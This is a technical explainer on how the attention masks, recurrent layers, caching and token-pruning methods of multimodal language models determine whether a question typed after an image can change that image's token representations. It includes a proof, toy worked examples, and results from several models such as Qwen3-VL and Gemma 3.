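# How multimodal architecture limits where instructions can change image-token representations

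## What image tokens are and what it means for an instruction to change them

A multimodal language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. For example, someone might upload a photo and type "What is the cat doing?" The model converts the photo into a series of vectors called image tokens, each a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The typed text is the instruction, whether it is a question or an order such as "describe this chart". The model converts it into a series of vectors too, roughly one per word or word fragment.

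Whether an instruction can change the image tokens depends on how the model's parts are connected. In many common models, a photo produces the same vectors whatever the user asks, and the question affects other parts of the computation. Other designs let the instruction change the image tokens. The claim that a task shapes what a model perceives, as well as what it reports, requires such a design. In models without one, the claim is false of the image tokens, even if the answers vary widely with the task.

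### From pixels to an answer

Most multimodal models have three parts, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, a connector converts these into vectors that a language model can take in, and the language model, here called the decoder, processes them along with the text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) lists Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Kimi K2.5 among the large recent models that feed encoder features into a shared language backbone in this way.

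*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for one example, Google's Gemma 3. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The encoder, a SigLIP network with about 417 million parameters, produces one feature vector for each patch. This type of encoder shares information among all the patches, so the vector for a patch of cat fur may also contain information about the sofa under the cat.

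The connector then averages neighbouring features into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors, each representing a region of 56 by 56 pixels. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) brings them to the width that the decoder expects. They then join the word vectors in one sequence, and the decoder treats both alike as the sequence passes through its layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position of the prompt into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

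Written as equations, following *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the route is short:

$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad \text{decoder input} = [\,Z\,;\,\mathrm{emb}(q)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the connector and $q$ the question, which $\mathrm{emb}$ turns into word vectors. The question appears only in the third expression, so in this standard design $V$ and $Z$ are the same for every question.

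A researcher can therefore record image vectors in three places: at the encoder's output, at the connector's output, and after each decoder layer. Reports should specify which, because results can differ between them. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested how well vectors from different places in LLaVA-OneVision 7B could match corresponding points on objects across pairs of photos. On the same photos, the connector output scored 36.9 and the best image vectors from inside the decoder scored 46.1.

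Actual models often depart from this basic design. Qwen3-VL has a small two-layer network as its connector, which merges each block of 2 by 2 features into one image token. But according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three decoder layers, a mechanism called DeepStack. Image information thus enters the decoder at several depths, though none of these added features carries any text. Some models drop the encoder altogether and feed projected patches straight into the decoder, as *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes. Those models have no encoder output to record, and the decoder has to do the visual processing itself.

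### Inside a decoder layer

The vector that a token position holds after a given layer is its hidden state. For position $i$ after layer $\ell$ the usual symbol is $h_i^{\ell}$, and Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

The first term is the old hidden state, carried over unchanged by the residual connection, so each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. After twenty layers, an image token's hidden state is a sum that still includes the connector's output as one term. The second term, $a_i^{\ell}$, comes from attention. The third comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each position independently.

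Attention is the only component of the layer that moves information between positions, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it is the one to understand in detail. The layer multiplies each position's hidden state by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of each position $j$. The higher the result, the more of $j$'s value flows into $i$. For all positions at once:

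$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query or key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by $V$ gives every position a weighted average of the values. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their results.

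That leaves $M$, the mask. It holds one number for every pair of positions, either 0 or minus infinity. Adding 0 changes nothing. Adding minus infinity drives the weight to exactly zero, because softmax exponentiates the scores first. A causal mask sets

$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

so that a position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, and to nothing later. Language models have this mask because they learn by predicting the next token, a pointless exercise if the next token is already in view.

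Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the second of three positions has scores of 2, 1 and 3 against positions one, two and three. Without a mask the weights come out at about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the third position dominates. With the causal mask they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Any change to the third position's key or value would now make no difference at all to the second position. (Papers vary in how they write the formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Understanding*, put $M$ inside the division by $\sqrt{d}$, which comes to the same thing, since 0 and minus infinity both survive division.)

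Gemma 3's attention mask is causal, except that tokens from the same image can attend to each other in both directions. Qwen3-VL's mask is causal for those tokens too.

### One image, two instructions

To test whether an instruction changes the image tokens, we can run the model twice with the same weights and the same image $I$, changing only the instruction in the prompt from $q_1$ to $q_2$. In each run, we record the hidden state of every image token $i$ at every decoder layer $\ell$. If $h_i^{\ell}(I,q_1)$ and $h_i^{\ell}(I,q_2)$ differ for any image token at layer $\ell$, the instruction has changed the image tokens by that layer.

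The comparison needs a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, ran this experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B. They used an image of a living room with a football match on the television and a sleeping cat, and asked "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?" With the image before the question, the cosine between the two sets of image tokens stayed at 1.000 in every layer. With the question before the image, it fell with depth and reached 0.825 at the final layer. The 0.825 comes from one picture and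 one pair of questions, so it may not be typical. The 1.000 follows from the mask and would hold for any picture.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector and its double have a similarity of 1. It can also hide real differences when a few entries are huge. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they have nothing in common outside the first entry. This matters in practice because Abhinandan and colleagues found that a handful of outlier dimensions dominated the raw size of the changes in their image tokens. Averaging loses more detail. Their test prompts contained 2,305 image tokens on average, and a single average per layer doesn't distinguish a small shift in all of them from a large shift in a few. One alternative is CKA, which compares whole sets of vectors at a time.

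### The path rule

The two results from the living room are instances of a general rule. We can draw the model's computation as a diagram with a dot for every vector at every stage, and an arrow from one dot to another wherever the first vector is used directly to compute the second. Inside the decoder, the residual connection adds an arrow from each hidden state to the next one at the same position, and attention adds arrows between positions wherever the mask allows it. **An image token can depend on the instruction only if a chain of arrows leads from an instruction token to it.** Without such a chain, every number used to compute the image token is the same under $q_1$ and $q_2$, so the image token is the same too, whatever the model's weights are.

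*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a diagram of this kind for a causal model that receives the image, then the user's prompt, then its own generated tokens. The image alone produces one hidden state, which the paper labels static. The hidden states at the response tokens are dynamic and change as the answer grows.

Information can pass from one token to another through intermediate tokens. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to the question, accuracy in the image-first order dropped only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question and could pass its content along. Similarly, an instruction can change image tokens that don't attend to it directly if they attend to a third token that the instruction can affect first.

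Tracing the chains also shows the earliest layer at which an instruction could change an image token, whatever the weights. In a decoder that receives the text first, this is the first layer, though in a trained model the text may have little effect there. Harwath and colleagues tested this on Gemma-4 12B, a 48-layer model without a vision encoder, which receives text before images. They put either a blank or a caption in front of each of 797 photos. The image tokens stayed almost identical between the two conditions (CKA close to 1.0) until layer 12, a quarter of the way through the model, and then diverged. In a second model, Inkling-Small, they barely changed before layer 10 and remained only slightly sensitive to the text up to layer 42. Both tests used captions and blanks, so the layer numbers may not carry over to questions.

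A change can also make the image representation worse. Liu and colleagues put a short text before the image and measured how well image vectors inside the decoder could separate the parts of a street scene. On night-time motorway scenes, a correct description of the setting raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, and a wrong one lowered it to 62.1. When the task was to match points between photos, naming the right object raised the score by 0.4 points and naming the wrong one lowered it by 1.2.

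### Changes that come from training

Training also changes image tokens, but it does so by altering the weights, so the same picture produces different vectors. Liu and colleagues compared the original SigLIP encoder with the version that LLaVA-OneVision's developers had fine-tuned. The original scored 59.1 at dividing images by object class, and the fine-tuned version, measured after the connector, scored 51.1. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs*, ran the same images and questions through successive checkpoints of a model to see how its attention patterns drifted. Both studies compare models with different weights. An instruction changes an image token, in the sense used here, only if the prompt changes the token while the weights stay fixed, as they do in the two-instruction experiment.

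In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the connector learns from triples of image, question and answer, so the training questions affect its weights. This is easy to confuse with an instruction changing the image tokens when the model is used. After training, the connector receives only image patches. It may have become better at picking out what questions tend to be about, but it will produce the same vectors for a given image whether the question is about the cat or the television.

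A harder case comes from *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026), which tested changes to both the prompt and the weights. With the weights unchanged, moving the question in front of the image cut InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MMStar, a test of visual understanding, from 61.6% to 35.5%. The study then updated some of the decoder's weights for each test item, in five small steps, to bring the model's question-first predictions closer to its image-first ones, and restored the original weights before the next item. Question-first accuracy rose to 61.5%. This second procedure runs while the model is in use and is driven by the item's own question, but it works by changing weights, so any difference it makes to the image tokens is an effect of training, even if it lasts for a single question.

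## Why later instructions cannot change image tokens in a causal decoder

Suppose a user uploads a photo and then types a question about it. If every layer of the decoder has a causal mask, the question cannot change the image tokens' representations at any layer. This is why the cosine in the living-room experiment stayed at 1.000 when the image came first. Each step of the proof relies on a particular feature of the model, so the proof also shows what a designer would have to change to get a different result.

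### The proof

Number the positions in the prompt from left to right, and let $b$ be the position of the last image token. Two runs of the model receive the same image $I$ and the same text before it, if there is any. They differ only after position $b$, where one prompt has the question $q_1$ and the other has $q_2$. The claim is that

$$h_i^{\ell}(I,q_1) = h_i^{\ell}(I,q_2) \quad \text{for every position } i \le b \text{ and every layer } \ell$$

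The proof is by induction over layers. It shows that the claim holds for the decoder's input, and that if the claim holds before a layer, it also holds after that layer.

The input vectors at every position up to $b$ are identical in both runs. The encoder and connector compute the vectors at the image positions from the picture alone. The vectors at any earlier text positions come from a lookup table with one entry per vocabulary token, and the tokens at those positions are the same in both runs.

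Now take a layer whose input is identical up to position $b$. It first normalises each hidden state, typically by dividing the vector by its own root mean square, which involves no other position. The position's query, key and value depend on that vector alone, so they are identical up to $b$ as well. For a position $i \le b$, attention computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

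where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score between $i$'s query and $j$'s key. Both sums stop at $i$, so every quantity in them is the same in the two runs, and so is $a_i$.

Without a mask, the question's tokens would add terms to the softmax denominator and so reduce the weight on every image token. The image tokens would then change even if the question's values were all zero. The causal mask keeps the question out of both the denominator and the weighted sum of values. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) writes out the mask row by row for an image followed by text, and a longer question only adds entries of minus infinity to an image token's row.

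After attention, the feed-forward network processes each position separately. Up to position $b$, the residual connections add vectors that are the same in both runs, so the layer's output is also the same at those positions. The next layer therefore starts from identical input up to $b$, and the same argument applies to all 36 decoder layers of Qwen3-VL-8B.

An image token also cannot receive information about the question indirectly through another token. It can attend only to positions up to $b$, and by the induction, no representation at those positions depends on the question. This is why the claim has to cover any text before the image as well as the image tokens themselves.

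The proof requires the causal mask to apply in every layer. If one layer let image tokens attend to the question, the image tokens could differ between the two runs from that layer onwards. The encoder and connector must also receive no text, since otherwise the two runs could start from different image tokens. Finally, the text before the image, including any system prompt, must match token for token.

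The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but on a real chip a prompt of a different length can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can cause tiny rounding differences. These differences don't always appear. When Abhinandan and colleagues converted the image tokens in the living-room test into word probabilities, the results for the two questions were identical to the last bit. That is a stricter check than a cosine of 1.000, which is rounded and ignores changes in vector length.

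The proof holds even without a causal mask within the image. Image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, as they can in Gemma 3, provided that none of them can attend to tokens after the image.

### A layer small enough to work by hand

In a toy model, every hidden state is a single number, and a layer only adds to each position's value the mean of the values at all positions it can see, including itself. The image has two tokens, with values 1 and 3. The question is one token, with value 5 for "What sport is on TV?" and −1 for "What is the cat doing?"

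With the image first, the first image token sees only itself, so it becomes 1 + 1 = 2. The second sees 1 and 3, whose mean is 2, and becomes 5. The text token sees all three. If it started as 5, the mean is 3 and it becomes 8. If it started as −1, the mean is 1 and it becomes 0. Putting the text first gives different image tokens for each question:

| Prompt order | Text token | Image tokens after the layer | Text token after the layer |
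|---|---|---|---|
| Image first | 5 | 2 and 5 | 8 |
| Image first | −1 | 2 and 5 | 0 |
| Text first | 5 | 4 and 6 | 10 |
| Text first | −1 | 1 and 4 | −2 |

When the image comes first, adding a second layer of the same kind still doesn't let the question affect the image tokens. They go from 2 and 5 to 4 and 8.5, whichever question follows. When the text comes first, the second layer widens the gap between the first image token's values under the two questions, which become 11 and 0.5.

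A real layer is far more complicated than taking a mean, but the complication doesn't matter here. Write the two image tokens as $x_1$ and $x_2$. With the image first, any causal layer turns them into $f(x_1)$ and $g(x_1, x_2)$ for some functions $f$ and $g$. More layers give more elaborate functions of the same inputs. Larger models have longer vectors and more weights, and training chooses among the possible versions of $f$ and $g$, but none of them takes the question as an input. In terms of derivatives, if $e_j$ is the word vector of an instruction token after the image, then

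$$\frac{\partial h_i^{\ell}}{\partial e_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \le b < j$$

This holds for every setting of the weights, so there is no better setting for training to find.

In each of two training stages, Wang and colleagues trained a model first on prompts with the text before the image and then on the usual image-first prompts, which doubled the training time. The method improved results on some benchmarks. But the finished model receives the image first and has an ordinary causal mask, so its image tokens are still the same for every question. The improvements must therefore come from better weights, which can make the image tokens more useful in general or help the text tokens use information from them.

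The same reasoning applies to mixture-of-experts models, a common design for very large models. The largest Qwen3-VL, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for any one token. In the usual design, a small router uses a token's hidden state to select a few feed-forward networks to process it, so this step still handles each position separately. An exception would be a router that makes tokens compete for a limited number of places in each network, because a question token could then take a place from an image token.

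### Position encodings

The toy layer ignores the order of the tokens it averages. Real models need some way to represent order, and many use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score between two positions works out as

$$(R_i\, q_i) \cdot (R_j\, k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k_j)$$

so it depends on how far apart they are and not on where they are in the prompt. A relative scheme like this might seem to tie each image token to everything around it, including the question. But an image token only uses distances to itself and to earlier positions, and a question at the end of the prompt changes none of those.

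Qwen3-VL gives each token three coordinates, for time, height and width. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* explains that an earlier version assigned each coordinate its own block of the vector, which gave the coordinates unequal ranges of rotation speeds and hurt performance on long videos. The newer version interleaves the coordinates so that each gets both fast and slow rotations. The proof requires only that an image token's coordinates come from its place in the picture and from what precedes the picture, which is true in both versions.

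Some methods for extending a model to longer prompts break this condition. They adjust the rotation speeds to the total prompt length, so a question long enough to trigger the adjustment could alter the image tokens before it.

### Visual features that enter at several depths

DeepStack looks like a harder case, because it gives the image tokens new information after the decoder has started work, and in principle that information could depend on anything. In Qwen3-VL it depends only on the image. After each of the first three layers, the hidden state at an image position becomes

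$$h_i^{\ell} + u_i^{\ell}(x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $u_i^{\ell}$ is the added encoder feature. Both runs add the same vector to the same hidden state, so the induction goes through.

DeepStack gives the decoder more visual detail without lengthening the sequence. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2024 version, in which the decoder starts with 576 image tokens from a view of the picture at 336 pixels a side. Four more groups of 576 vectors come from a version at 672 pixels a side, and the model adds one group after each of the first four layers. It thus takes in 2,880 visual vectors while the image occupies only 576 positions. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1 has seven such later inputs, three from intermediate encoder layers and four from a query transformer.

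To test whether the later inputs affect answers, Du and colleagues recoloured an object in a photo from red to blue and asked what colour it was. They supplied the blue version either only at the decoder's input or only at the later layers, with the red version elsewhere. Across 128 edits to 64 photos, the original DeepStack model's answer changed in 63% of cases when only the later inputs had the new colour, against 5% when only the first input had it. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, changing only the first input altered 65–74% of the answers, and changing only the later inputs altered none.

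However, the later inputs to Qwen3-VL matter when the first input is poor. In a test with striped shapes, Du and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model one stripe direction at the input and a conflicting one at the later layers. The later inputs switched 20% of its answers when the first input was sharp, and 81% when it was slightly blurred.

So an image token after layer 3 can contain visual information that it lacked at the start, and this information can decide the answer. This added information alone should make the token change from layer to layer in a single run. Comparing the same layer under two instructions removes this effect, because the added features are the same in both runs. If the instruction could influence $u_i^{\ell}$, the proof would fail at the layer where the feature enters.

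### Layers that run from left to right

Some recent models, such as Qwen3.5, use recurrent layers in place of most attention layers. These recurrent layers have no attention mask in the usual sense. In the model card for the 9-billion-parameter version, Alibaba's Qwen team describes it as a "Causal Language Model with Vision Encoder" and lists 32 layers in eight identical blocks. Each block has three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer.

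Ordinary attention compares each position with all the earlier ones. A Gated DeltaNet layer instead keeps a single matrix of fixed size, the state, and updates it at each position from left to right:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after position $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new key and value are written to it. The output $o_t$ is the state applied to the query at position $t$. $S_t$ contains keys and values only from positions up to $t$. These layers also include a short causal convolution, which mixes each position with a few earlier ones.

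Suppose a layer's state is a single number that starts at 0, and at each step the layer halves it and adds the current token. After image tokens 1 and 3, the state is 3.5. A question token of 5 then changes it to 6.75, while a question token of −1 changes it to 0.75. Either way, the layer has already produced its outputs at the image positions, so the question cannot change them.

With masked attention, a developer could let image tokens attend to the question by changing some mask entries from minus infinity to 0. A recurrent layer has no such mask, so it would need a second pass from right to left or some other change to how it works.

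*Just MLPs* (2026) describes the same direction of flow in Qwen3.5-4B. Image tokens write to the recurrent state, and later text tokens retrieve the visual information with their own queries. The study blocked these writes in the recurrent layers and, separately, stopped text tokens from reading image tokens in the full-attention layers. The model depended on visual information much more in some layers than in others.

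When the images come before the question, influence runs only from the images to the question, though descriptions of these models can suggest that it runs both ways. For example, *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), which compares Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 on pairs of satellite or aerial images, notes that Qwen3.5 has dropped DeepStack and that its images and question "interact more directly" inside the decoder.

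In sparse attention, each position attends to a selection of the earlier positions. This only removes connections from a causal decoder, so it can't create a path from the question to the image, as long as the selection doesn't depend on later tokens.

### Processing an image once for many questions

If the image tokens are the same for every question, a model can compute them once and reuse them. A later token that attends to an image token uses only the image token's key and value, so the model can store the image tokens' keys and values from every layer in a key-value cache and discard their queries.

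In the two-layer toy model, the cache would hold 1 and 3 for the first layer and 2 and 5 for the second. When the question token 5 arrives, the first layer turns it into 8, as before. The second layer takes the mean of 2, 5 and 8, which is 5, and produces 13. If the question token is −1 instead, the first layer produces 0 and the second about 2.33. Both questions use the same stored numbers, so the model does not have to process the picture again.

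Language models already keep such a cache while they generate text, to avoid reprocessing the whole prompt for every new word. Liu and colleagues describe the image's part of the cache as a fixed stand-in for the picture that all later text can draw on. Later text includes the model's own output, so a model that reasons at length before answering uses the same stored image keys and values at the end as at the beginning.

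Caching the image can save a lot of computation because images take up so much of the prompt. In the test prompts of Abhinandan and colleagues, the image took up 2,305 tokens, while the system prompt and question together averaged only 65. Ten separate questions about one picture would require processing 23,700 prompt tokens without caching, but at most 2,955 with the image cached, about an eighth as many. Computation doesn't fall by quite as much as the token count because the new tokens still have to attend to the image.

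Recurrent layers allow the same kind of reuse, but the model has to store the state after the last image token. Processing a question changes this state, so the model needs to keep an unmodified copy and start each question from it. In Qwen3.5-9B, this would apply to 24 of the 32 layers, and the other eight would have ordinary keys and values.

Cached image tokens cannot be reused across questions when the question comes first. The toy image tokens were 4 and 6 after one question and 1 and 4 after the other, so a cache made for one would be wrong for the other. More generally, a design in which the instruction changes the image tokens has to recompute them for each new instruction, at least from the layer where the change begins. A developer can test the assumptions by storing the image's keys and values from a run with one question, using them to answer another, and comparing the result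 with a fresh run. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, something after the image has influenced the image tokens.

### Which models the proof covers

Most chat models accept an image before or after the text, so the prompt determines the order. The proof therefore applies to a model with a causal mask only when the image comes first. Abhinandan and colleagues report that most model cards recommend putting the image first, and they cite the cards for Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3.

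*Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds search models on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, agrees with the model card that image and text tokens form one sequence, which a causal backbone then processes. Training included sequences that mixed text and images, so the model has no single fixed order for the two.

| Model | Which prompt tokens an image token can read | Image-first prompts | Source for the mask |
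|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Llama-3-LLaVA-NeXT 8B | Itself and earlier tokens | Usual | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Itself and earlier tokens | Recommended | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Itself and earlier tokens | Recommended | Model code, read by Abhinandan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 2B and 9B | Itself and earlier tokens | Depends on the prompt | Qwen; *Ovis-Embedding* |
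| Gemma 3 27B | Earlier tokens and the whole of its own image | Recommended | Model code, read by Abhinandan and colleagues |

When the image comes before the instruction, the proof applies to every model in the table. It may well apply to many others, but a similar layout is not enough to show that it does. Gemma 3, for example, has the same three parts as Qwen3-VL but a different attention mask. Checking the code is the safest way to find out whether the proof applies to models such as InternVL-3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

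Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B in December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the model accepts images and combines sparse attention with linear attention, the family that includes Gated DeltaNet. The proof also covers this model if both kinds of layer use only earlier positions, as language models normally require. The report doesn't mention the mask for image tokens, but anyone can check it because the model is public.

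Outsiders can't check the mask in closed models, because they have neither the code nor the weights, and the developers don't disclose it. Wang and colleagues say that most open and proprietary models put images before text, but their examples, MM-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5, are both several generations old. Abhinandan and colleagues cite Google's prompting guide for Gemini and Microsoft's for GPT-4V, among other sources, for the advice to put images first. This advice is evidence about which order works best, but not about the mask, since Gemma 3's model card gives the same advice.

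Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba announced a change to the attention mechanism but had not published a technical report or a detailed model card. Without those, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether a question typed after a photo can change Qwen4-Max's image tokens.

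## What can still change image tokens in an image-first prompt

An "image-first" prompt usually puts the image before the question but after some other text. The software around the model may also resize or crop the picture, or drop some image tokens to save time, and may do so differently for different questions. Any of these can break an assumption of the proof without causing an error message. If the image tokens then differ between two questions, the instruction may have changed them, or the difference may be an artefact of the set-up.

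### Text before the image

Most chat models receive a system prompt, a block of general instructions from the developer, before anything from the user. The chat template, which formats the conversation for the model, adds markers at the start of each turn. A photo in the user's first message comes after the system prompt and the markers that open that message, so its image tokens can attend to both.

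Abhinandan and colleagues measured the effect at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B, halfway through the decoder. Their system prompt was a generic description of a helpful assistant talking to a curious user. When this prompt came before the image, the mean cosine similarity between the image tokens and those from the image alone was 0.91. When the image came first, the similarity was exactly 1.000, as the proof requires.

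The 0.91 comes from comparing a system prompt with no system prompt, so it shows that earlier text can change image tokens but doesn't measure the effect of any particular instruction. In an experiment that varies only the question after the image, the system prompt's effect is the same in both runs and cancels out. Measuring the effect of an instruction inside the system prompt would require comparing two system prompts, ideally of equal length, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

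Putting the system prompt before the image also raised accuracy slightly, from 0.339 to 0.350 on NaturalBench, a set of difficult questions about photos, and from 0.280 to 0.318 on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right images. The change in the image tokens may not be the cause, because moving the system prompt also removes it from between the image and the question and makes the prompt match the format used in training.

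An instruction in the system prompt can therefore change the image tokens. If a developer writes "You check X-rays for fractures" there, the image tokens can depend on that task even though the user's question comes later. Earlier messages work the same way. If a user writes "I want to know whether a mushroom is safe to eat" and sends the photo in the next message, the photo's tokens can attend to the first message but not to any follow-up question. If the user sends the same photo again, the second copy's tokens can depend on everything the user asked in between.

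The text before the image can differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the instruction. For example, a template might insert today's date, so runs on different days would produce slightly different image tokens. The simplest check is to print every token before the image in both runs and compare them.

### Dropping image tokens inside the decoder

Because images take up so many positions, researchers have developed many methods for discarding some image tokens partway through the decoder. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2024) introduced an early one, FastV. After a chosen layer, FastV ranks the image tokens by the average attention they receive from all other tokens and drops the lowest-ranked. Dropping half of them after layer 2 cut the computation of LLaVA-1.5-13B by 45% without lowering its average score. Some of the attention used for ranking comes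 from the question, so the question can influence which image tokens remain.

*PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the instruction more directly. It compares the query of the last instruction token with the key of each image token, drops the image tokens that match worst, and repeats this at several depths.

A more recent method, DeFT, from Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, shows the whole path from question to image token. Suppose an image has 1,000 tokens and the aim is to keep 200:

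1. Before the decoder, DeFT ranks the tokens by attention inside the vision encoder, which doesn't involve the question. It keeps the 200 best and a reserve of one fifth of the other 800, so 360 in total.
2. These 360 tokens go through the first 18 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-VL-8B. With the image first, they are still the same for every question.
3. At the midpoint, DeFT adds up the attention that each image token receives from the text. It keeps the 200 highest scorers and drops the other 160.
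4. The last 18 layers process only these 200 image tokens and the text.

The question can change the image tokens in the last step. Leaving out any text before the image, attention at a surviving image token $i$ now computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \in S(q),\; j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $S(q)$ is the set of image tokens that survived under question $q$. The sum still contains no question token, but the question has decided which image tokens it contains. The weights change too, because the softmax now spreads them over a different set.

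The toy layer from the previous section, which adds to each value the mean of all the values visible to it, gives an example. Suppose three image tokens have the values 2, 5 and 9 at the midpoint. The model keeps the first and third tokens for a question about the television, and the second and third for a question about the cat. In the next layer, the third token becomes 9 + 5.5 = 14.5 for the first question and 9 + 7 = 16 for the second. If the model had kept the same tokens for both questions, the third token would have had the same value.

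This makes the image tokens depend on the instruction, but only in a limited way. The question determines which parts of the picture the surviving tokens can still use, but none of its content enters them. With a causal mask, a missing token can directly affect only the surviving tokens that come after it.

FastV's selection of image tokens may also depend less on the question than its design suggests. Zou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs*, found that FastV tends to keep tokens from the beginning and end of the image sequence, and that mostly the same positions received high attention across different samples.

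Kang and colleagues tested this more directly, using two questions for each of 300 images in each of four benchmarks. They divided every image into eight regions and hid one at a time to measure how much each mattered for the correct answer. Then they checked whether the model's attention ranked the regions in the same order, using attention from either the matching question or the other question about the same image. In the early layers, the two rankings agreed poorly, and attention from the matching question had little advantage. In the middle layers, the agreement and the matching question's advantage both increased substantially. A method that selects tokens after layer 2 therefore has much less question-specific information to use than one that selects them at layer 18.

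The timing of the final selection also affected accuracy. With 80% of the image tokens removed, DeFT kept 94.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's full performance when it made the final selection at the midpoint, and 86.6% when it made it a quarter of the way through. FastV kept 75.8%. These scores don't measure how much the remaining image tokens changed, because the text tokens also benefit from a better selection.

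*Find the Fungible* (2026) selects image tokens using a learned score instead of raw attention. It places four extra tokens, called registers, after the user's prompt, where they can attend to both the image and the question. Halfway through the decoder, a small trained module scores each image token by comparing it with the registers, then keeps the highest-scoring image tokens and discards the rest along with the registers.

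Dropping tokens can also distort the measurement. After selection, the fiftieth remaining vector may represent part of the television in one run and part of the sofa in the other. Comparing them would show a large difference even if neither vector had changed. The comparison should match tokens by their original position in the image and use only those that were kept in both runs.

### Selecting tokens before the decoder

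Other methods reduce the number of image tokens before the decoder starts, and some do this without using the question. HoloV, proposed by Zou and colleagues, divides the image tokens into local crops, gives each crop a quota of tokens to keep, and chooses them using only visual information. LLaVA-1.5 kept 95.8% of its performance after HoloV removed 88.9% of the image tokens. For a given image, the decoder receives the same tokens whatever the question, so the proof applies to the tokens that remain. The proposal also includes an option to feed information from the discarded tokens back in at a middle layer when the model is uncertain. Because uncertainty can depend on the question, this option may be an exception if it affects the image positions, which users would need to check.

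If the selection uses the question, the decoder receives a different set of tokens for each question. *Bifocal* (2026) describes two such methods. CRISP selects tokens by comparing keywords from the instruction with the connector's output. Each selected token enters the decoder with its vector unchanged, but has different neighbours from the first layer on. ICCTP groups and compresses image tokens around nouns in the instruction. A combined vector can differ between questions even before it enters the decoder, because it may combine different patches.

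An early selection of image tokens can even use information from deep inside the decoder. *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) describes an experiment that ran LLaVA-NeXT-7B twice per question. The first run used the full image and recorded attention at every layer. The second kept only the 11.1% of image tokens with the highest scores from one of those layers and dropped the rest at the decoder's input. The mask is causal within each run, but information about the question passes from the end of the first run to the start of the second.

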